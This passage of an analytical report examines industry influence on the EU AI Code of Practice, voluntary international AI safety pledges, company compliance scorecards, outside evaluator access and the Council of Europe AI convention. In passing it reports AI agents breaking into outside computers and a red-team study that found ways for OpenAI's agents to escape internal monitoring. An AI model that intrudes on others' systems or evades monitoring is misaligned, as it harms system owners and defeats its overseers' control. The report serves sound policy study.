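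The campaign groups also looked at the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, Accenture had bought Intellera, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank CEPS. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June 2025 the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. That role is modest, but a chair with hundreds of submissions to read may depend on the summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such corporate ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

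### What changed between drafts

Three disputed points show how the text moved.

| Issue | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that developers must assess | Moved to a list for "potential consideration" | Not on the mandatory list; developers must assess it if their own analysis finds it systemic |
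| Training data obtained from third parties | Developers check it for copyright problems | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information | No specific measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent it, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of use |

The discrimination clause is the campaign groups' best evidence of company influence. In lobby papers to EU member states, Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording for demoting it, and the third draft did so. But the companies also had a legal argument, because the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and less advanced models can also discriminate. The chairs may have given in to lobbying or been persuaded by the legal argument, and the sequence of drafts is consistent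 with either.

The companies succeeded in removing a copyright duty to check third-party datasets, which weakened and then disappeared. This matters because developers do not collect all their training data themselves. Industry also won a softer clause on infringing output, but lost part of that gain when the clause became stricter again between the third draft and the final text. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts five copyright measures in the final Code, including a duty to respect website owners' opt-outs when collecting data from the web.

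Critics objected both that the drafts weakened the law and that they demanded too much. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including its rapporteur Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to express "grave concern" that the Code was diluting the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper filed in the German parliament's register, called the second draft's rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU also objected in writing. Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that the drafts were balanced, since each side has a reason to complain whatever the text contains.

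### What the safety chapter asks for

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it turns the duty in Article 55 into a sequence of steps.

1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will judge and reduce risks, and gives it to the AI Office.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. The developer has to look for others itself.
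3. It tests the model and brings in independent evaluators. It can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searched and found nobody qualified.
4. It compares the results with risk levels that it defined in advance, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office a report that sets out the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model.
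6. It keeps monitoring the model after release and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

In the fourth step, the company sets its own pass mark and must justify it in writing. Neither the Code nor the Act sets a threshold that every developer must meet.

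Much of this resembles the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024, which also tie safeguards to capability levels that the company defines. This could be called capture by dependence, since the regulated firms supplied the regulation's basic design. But hardly anyone else had written detailed rules for testing frontier models, and the drafters added an outside reader and the possibility of a fine, which a company can't provide for itself. The borrowing would be more troubling if the drafters had left out a risk that companies preferred to ignore. Two of the four compulsory risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, were the ones at issue when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside computers in 2026.

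### Who signed, and what refusal costs

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign, and neither did DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other leading Chinese developer.

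Refusing to sign the Code carries no penalty in itself. Meta has the same duties as OpenAI and faces the same maximum fine, but it has to make its own case that it complies. The European Commission promises signatories "increased trust", and the Act requires it to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The size of any reduction is unknown because the Commission has not yet fined a model developer.

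A company that doesn't sign the Code also loses a seat on the signatories' taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The signatories have set it up to discuss how to apply the Code consistently, so they continue to influence the rules after publication by helping to interpret them.

Developers' main bargaining power during the drafting was that they could refuse to sign. The code was voluntary, and it would have embarrassed the Commission if no leading developer had signed. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to concede only enough to get the companies to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. The drafters made changes and Meta still refused, which suggests that concessions are an unreliable way to secure participation. When the final text appeared, Commission vice-president Virkkunen recommended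 it to developers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

### Technical standards

The Code is meant to be temporary. Developers can rely on it until European standards take effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

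Standards have more legal weight than the Code. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write them, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, produces the drafts. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law unless an authority shows that it doesn't.

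The committee's experts come through the national bodies. Their employers usually pay for their time, and the work takes years, which favours organisations that can spare an engineer for that long. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) cites numerous investigations that found outsized industry influence on regulatory standards. This influence is harder to trace than lobbying on the Code, where one can at least compare public drafts. An engineer who proposes a weaker test may be protecting an employer or know that the stricter test does not work.

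JTC 21 has concentrated on standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Those standards were late, so companies knew that the law required "accuracy" and "robustness" but had no agreed way to demonstrate either. The delay gave companies that wanted the law postponed a reasonable argument. There is no good evidence that companies caused it on purpose, and a committee that decides by consensus on a new technology can run late without anyone obstructing it.

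### What industry got from the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 in a package of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and gave the missing standards as a main reason. It estimated that the changes would save businesses and administrations between €297 million and €433 million. It published no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no alternatives worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept, because the package delayed some of the Act's central duties and a shorter delay would have been an obvious alternative.

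Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with lobby papers, article by article. The two groups published it in January, before Parliament and the Council had negotiated the law, so the final version allows a fairer count of the lobby requests that were adopted. DigitalEurope and DOT Europe, which appear in the table, are trade associations whose members include the largest American technology companies.

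| What industry asked for | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the duties for high-risk systems until at least 12 months after standards appear (DigitalEurope) | Tie the start to the availability of standards | New fixed dates, 12 to 16 months later than planned |
| Pause implementation and enforcement of the whole Act (Meta) | No | No |
| End registration of systems that a company itself judges not to be high-risk (DOT Europe) | Yes | No, registration stays |
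| Allow sensitive personal data for detecting bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models (Google) | Yes | Yes, if strictly necessary and with safeguards |

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Industry had asked for more time, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that member states had also complained about the pace. Negotiators kept the registration duty and restored the "strict necessity" test for sensitive data, as Abreu Advogados' *AI Omnibus Council and European Parliament reach provisional agreement* reports. The Commission's proposal was therefore closer to the lobby papers than the law that Parliament and the Council adopted was.

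The Omnibus changed little for frontier models. Developers' duties under Articles 53 and 55 stayed in place, and enforcement began on schedule in August 2026. The Omnibus did make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. Large developers may not mind, because although this gives the Commission more power over them, it spares them from dealing with authorities in 27 countries.

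### What researchers have counted

In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) asked whether companies want weaker rules than other organisations do. They used responses to a consultation that the Commission held in 2020, before it proposed the AI Act. They kept 505 of the 1,216 responses, after removing those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. They averaged each organisation's answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, to six questions about possible harms from AI and to six about the importance of various mandatory requirements.

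| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGO | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were clearly less worried and less supportive of strict rules, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. They still rated mandatory requirements above 4 ("important"). Technology companies scored 4.06 on strictness, compared with 4.22 for other businesses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

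These answers predate ChatGPT and concern AI in general. A company can also support "human oversight" in a questionnaire but oppose the clause that defines it. The study establishes that business has distinct preferences but does not measure whether business gets what it wants.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, 13 of them in the United States, about how companies influence policy. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy. The interviewers showed each expert a prepared list of mechanisms, which probably raised the counts, and the counts do not show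 whether the mechanisms worked.

Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was one of the arguments that most often accompanied these instances. Their definition of capture is very broad. One of the two most common categories covers companies that break existing laws or interpret them contentiously, for instance on copyright, which a company can do without influencing any regulator. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

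The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up by a third from €113 million in 2023. That total covers every digital law, and nobody has worked out how much of it went on the AI Act. The groups also counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament in the current term, against one in the whole previous term. That rise is probably due in part to far-right parties winning more seats in 2024 and to a change in disclosure rules. Since late 2023, Parliament has required all its members to publish their meetings with lobbyists, where previously only those with a formal role on a law had to.

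In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one version of capture by dependence, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. They extracted the citations from 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to US federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Companies cited less than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities gave 2.4 times as many citations as companies, and civil society groups gave 2.3 times as many.

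Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. The result is useful but narrow, because a developer's most valuable information is unpublished and would seldom be cited, and a company with access to a private workshop can make its case there.

### Separating influence from capture

The best argument for involving companies is that the Code would have been worse without them. Wei and colleagues accept that some company participation is unavoidable and desirable. A drafter who has never tested a frontier model might demand a test that nobody can run, or miss one that every laboratory already uses.

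Several duties also survived opposition. An expert at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had resisted outside evaluation, which remains in the Code, though with exceptions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (November 2023) concluded that large technology companies had largely succeeded in keeping requirements for foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, out of the AI Act. A month later, negotiators agreed on the duties that the AI Office now enforces. The group says lobbying severely weakened these duties, and it may well be right, but companies that had captured the process would hardly have accepted fines of up to 3 percent of turnover.

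However, the survival of a rule does not prove that it is independent of companies' influence. Companies may ask for more than they expect to get, so that a compromise gives them what they wanted.

The campaign groups' method has a related flaw, because it starts from industry's successes. Suppose companies make 200 demands, civil society groups make 100, and the drafters accept a fifth of each. A report that listed only the companies' 40 successes would make the drafters seem to favour industry, although they had treated both sides alike. A fair test would record the changes requested in every submission on the second draft and check whether the third draft moved in that direction. Cases where companies and civil society groups asked for opposite things would be the most informative. Nobody has published such a count for the Code.

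Even a lopsided count would only establish influence. To show capture by pressure, a researcher would need evidence that the drafters changed their text after a threat and without a new argument. The researcher could look for this evidence in the minutes of the developers' workshops and the chairs' correspondence. The researcher would then have to show that the weaker text harmed the public, for instance because a developer missed a danger that the deleted test would have caught.

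Capture by dependence would leave less written evidence, because the drafters would believe what companies had told them. The way to find it is to check the companies' claims. If a developer said that outside evaluators could not test a model properly within a month, the AI Office could use its new powers to give evaluators a month and see whether that was enough.

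## Voluntary international commitments signed by companies

Unlike the Code of Practice, the pledges that companies sign at international summits are not backed by law, so a company that breaks one has usually done nothing illegal.

Under most of these pledges, a company promises to manage severe risks, decides which risks are too severe to accept, tests its own models and publishes an account of what it did. If it breaks the promise, it may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of governments, but nobody can fine it or take a model off the market for doing so.

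Suppose a company decides not to release any model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The company itself still has to judge, often as a launch date approaches, who counts as a novice, how much help is "real" and whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough.

### Seoul, Hiroshima and New Delhi

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, along with Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

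Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

That promise is serious because a bad test result could lead a company to cancel a product. But the company chooses the threshold, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It may withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, and it may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

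The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers in 2023, with 11 commitments on matters such as risk management and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies have not signed this code in the way they sign some national pledges. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in an OECD questionnaire about how they apply the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true. The questionnaire's main advantage is that every company answers the same questions, which makes evasive answers easier to spot.

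At the India summit in February 2026, companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test the systems better in under-represented languages and cultures (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Asia Group's *The big picture India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories.

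Usage statistics can help governments understand how AI affects jobs, and they are hard to get elsewhere. But neither promise limits what a company trains or releases. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had urgently discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome.

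| | Seoul, 2024 | Hiroshima reporting, 2025 | India, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies at first, more later | No signature; companies choose whether to report | At least 11 companies | Ten companies and six states at first |
| What they promise | A safety framework, and no release if risks stay intolerable | Answers to a common questionnaire | Usage statistics and tests in more languages | Common evaluation methods, shutdown mechanisms and incident reporting |
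| Who sets risk thresholds | Each company | Each company, if it has any | No thresholds | No common thresholds; national authorities may set standards |
| Who checks | The company, and outsiders it admits | Nobody; the OECD only publishes | No outside checker | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
| What follows a breach | Loss of reputation | Loss of reputation | Loss of reputation | Loss of reputation |

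### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 people, many of them by video, to discuss the risks of frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Representatives of the UN and the OECD also took part, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The list of participants included no official representative of the EU, as Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* noted, even though the EU has direct power over developers.

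The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It cites the Hiroshima and Seoul texts and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" as groundwork. The full text has three parts and appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Signatories will work towards shared technical standards and testing tools, focusing mainly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

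The second is responsibility according to each party's role. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks are known. They also promise mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training or internal use.

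The third is information sharing and early warning. Signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and promptly sharing news of serious cyber and control incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The shutdown promise clearly covers models that a company is still testing, which the AI Act may not cover. But it only requires the company to have a shutdown mechanism, and sets no conditions under which the company must use it.

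Other passages commit the signatories to less than they seem to. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets in one evaluator on its own terms need not change anything. The promise to comply with national standards requires nothing in a country that has none. The parties agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

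Many governments would struggle to run the early-warning system even if the companies cooperated fully. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose writing group worked mainly at Beijing institutions, used public information up to the end of August to assess 24 countries. It found that at most seven of them, fewer than 30 percent, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

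#### Who signed and who did not

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six states to sign (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil society and research groups also endorsed the text, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

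By the next day, the Dutch government's list had nine states, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. It left out Sakana AI without explanation. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits the word.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 48 percent of the compute available to the five large US developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, none of which signed, had the rest.

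Google and Meta had signed international pledges in Seoul and again in New Delhi, so they do not refuse them on principle. The United States and China had both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a broad, non-binding text adopted by 88 countries and organisations. The Paris text is more specific about safety and has far fewer adherents. This is consistent with the suspicion that demanding texts attract fewer signatures, but a hastily arranged video meeting would also attract fewer than a five-day summit.

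#### No shared risk limits

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Call lacks force. Its signatories have not agreed on shared limits on risk, so two developers can get the same alarming score on the same test, make opposite decisions, and both say they kept their commitments.

At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop common thresholds for severe risk. They planned to have proposals ready for the French summit in early 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris Call, issued thirty months after Seoul, contained no such thresholds.

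The Call is sensible to seek agreement on evaluation methods before limits. A shared limit is of little use until everybody measures risk in the same way, since the number of attempts a model gets can determine its score. But the signatories set no date for finishing the methods and did not promise to agree on limits afterwards.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework, and an outsider can quickly check whether they did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that 12 frameworks existed in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. At least 16 companies had signed, so at least four had not published one. Some may have had no frontier model.

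Stelling and colleagues then assessed what the 12 frameworks contain. They work at or with SaferAI, a French non-profit that later endorsed the Paris Call. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company against them. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

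They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_{ik}$ is company $i$'s score on it, then

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k\, s_{ik} \qquad P = \sum_k w_k \max_i s_{ik}$$

where $S_i$ is the company's total and $P$ is the ceiling. Take two companies and two equally weighted criteria. One company scores 60 and 0, the other 0 and 40. Their totals are 30 and 20, but the ceiling is 50. For the real frameworks it was 54 percent, three times the median.

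| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is largest for governance, where immature science is the weakest excuse because banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail anything close to a dedicated executive risk officer. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

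Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written rather than what they do, so a low score does not show that a company behaves badly. They also recorded whether a commitment was present without assessing its quality. The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, but the peer ceiling partly addresses this concern because it includes only practices that some AI company has already written into its own framework.

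The available evidence on companies' conduct comes from a national scheme. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

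The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. That average is inflated because companies that make no images or audio got full marks on the commitment to watermark them. Without that commitment, the average falls to roughly 47 percent.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five got at most two points out of three. Together they had at most ten of the 48 available points, or 21 percent.

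Here too the scores measure disclosure. A company with excellent security gets zero if it discloses nothing about it, and it may have good reasons not to. The study also cannot separate the effect of the promise from what companies would have done anyway. For example, all 16 reported their models' capabilities, which any seller would want to do.

Anthropic scored 80 percent in the White House study and 34 percent in the assessment of frameworks. The figures are compatible because companies earn points in the first mostly by showing some evidence of a vaguely worded action, while the second requires the kind of detail an aviation regulator would expect.

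### Anthropic's pause commitment

Both studies describe a single point in time, and companies can change their voluntary commitments at any time afterward. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, regardless of what its competitors did, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

The usual argument for such a change is that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. This may well be true, but it was equally true when companies made these promises, and at Seoul they agreed to hold back any model whose risks they could not control, whatever anyone else did. It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments, because they let a company revise its approach if it explains itself publicly.

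The case also shows how unreliable reputation is as a penalty. Anthropic was publicly quarrelling with the US Department of Defense in the same weeks, and CeSIA complained in *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* that most observers were too absorbed by that dispute to notice the broken commitment. Nine months later, on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Anthropic might care about such criticism as it prepares to sell shares to the public, but it has not restored the commitment.

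### Testing by permission and testing by right

Scorecards that rely on published documents cannot settle whether a model is dangerous. For that, somebody outside the company has to test it.

Several governments have set up technical institutes that test AI models. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate more closely and to connect these institutes in a network, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods, for instance by running the same tests on the same model in several countries and working out why the scores differ. The Paris Call includes a request that the network make methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in other regions.

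The network has no right to access any developer's models. Each institute arranges its own access, usually by agreement with the developer. Wang and colleagues found that, of 16 companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the US government. Both had signed memoranda that let the US institute test their models directly.

Private evaluators now get deeper access than that. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each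 works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with bank examiners fails on one point, because a bank cannot choose its examiner or send one home.

| | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | AI Office under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The company, by agreement | The Commission |
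| Access to the company's systems | As far as the agreement allows | Up to whatever employees can reach |
| Models still in training or testing | Yes, if the company agrees | Disputed |
| Control over publication | The company can redact | The Commission decides, within confidentiality rules |
| If the company refuses | No test | A possible fine |
| If the evaluator finds a serious danger | It can publish a warning | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

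The Commission's legal right to carry out evaluations under Article 92 is much stronger on paper than access that depends on companies' permission, but access by permission has so far led to more testing. The Commission has not announced any Article 92 evaluations, while METR published two substantial reports on the inside of these companies in the autumn of 2026.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found several ways for OpenAI's own AI agents to escape monitoring. It also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run of its most capable models. A regulator whose powers may begin only at release could have missed the earlier gap.

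In the other report, from November, METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and concluded that AI was probably causing most of the recent speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers cannot check much of the basis for this conclusion. METR still published the conclusion and criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

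An evaluator that depends on a developer's permission may also choose less awkward questions, or accept redactions it would otherwise have fought, to protect its access for the following year. A legal right of access removes that pressure, but it does not supply people who know how to test frontier models, and METR may have as many of them as the AI Office. The Commission could appoint evaluators like METR, but their recent contracts with developers would count against their independence.

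In *Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA complains more broadly that a pressure cooker needs a third party's certificate before it can go on sale in Europe, whereas a frontier model does not. This contrast is slightly overstated, because signatories of the Code of Practice must bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions.

### Whether promises lead to law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary commitments see them as a precursor to law. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that he hoped the New Delhi promises would begin "a process leading to binding international agreements". The White House commitments were explicitly temporary, and companies were to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

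Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary commitment that became a requirement. In 2024, companies promised to write them. By 2026, California required large developers to publish one, and signatories of the EU's Code had to give theirs to the AI Office. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

European negotiators had agreed on the EU law's duties for frontier models five months before the Seoul summit, so the promise companies made there did not lead to the law. The companies' frameworks influenced only how the Code specified those duties.

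Critics think voluntary promises reduce the pressure on legislators. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues that companies will abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles. The summit record gives this view some support. Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, trace how the discussion shifted from existential risk at Bletchley Park to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi, and the companies' promises shifted in the same direction.

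But weak pledges could result from governments' reluctance to regulate rather than cause it. Showing that pledges delay law would require a case in which legislators were ready to act but held back because companies had signed one. None of the studies described here looked for such a case. The European experience suggests that pledges don't delay law, since the EU went ahead with enforcement in August 2026 even though most leading developers had signed at Seoul.

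If a law lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a strong incentive to make the framework vaguer. Stelling and colleagues already found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development, and some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Comparing frameworks from before and after January 2026, when California's law took effect, would show whether fines make these problems worse.

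So far, lawmakers have been much readier to require developers to write a framework than to set any limit on risk. The EU's Code retains the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, but the developer still decides what counts as too dangerous. The Paris Call could change that, because its signatories have promised to comply with any national standards a competent authority sets. They would have to obey a binding standard anyway, so the promise would matter for a standard that has no legal force yet, or if governments made the promise a condition of doing business, as Macron has since proposed.

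## What treaties and United Nations bodies can ask of companies

States can turn a summit promise into law by writing it into a treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and companies cannot ratify treaties. For a treaty to affect a developer in San Francisco, a government with power over that developer has to ratify it, pass a law that applies its terms to companies, and enforce that law. The US could do this as the developer's home government, and any country where the developer sells could do it for its own market. A developer that ignores the treaty's terms breaks no rule if governments ratify the treaty and then do nothing, although those governments are violating it.

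### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Each party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For companies' other work, including most of what a frontier developer does, Article 3 requires a party only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose.

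The state can choose to extend the treaty's main chapters to companies or to take "other appropriate measures". It must announce its choice in a declaration, which it may amend at any time. After ratifying, one state could pass a law that requires risk assessments, while another could publish voluntary guidelines and argue that these were appropriate.

The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a status table kept by the Dutch government, showed three declarations in late October 2026 on how parties will cover companies. Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to them. Ukraine chose other measures, which it did not specify. The EU will apply the chapters through its AI Act and other existing law, so its ratification requires almost nothing new of developers.

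At that date 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, so it was not in force. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. If San Marino, Andorra, Liechtenstein and Uruguay, which have all signed, ratified the convention, it would be in force but have almost no effect on any leading developer.

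The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is worded more broadly than the AI Act's "real world conditions" for testing. It also fits the Hugging Face intrusion better, since agents that get into other people's computers can expose private data. A government that wanted to regulate unreleased models could cite this exception.

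Enforcement would be weak even if the treaty took effect. Each party would report to a conference of all the parties within two years, and periodically after that. The conference could recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes, but it could not penalise a state or a company.

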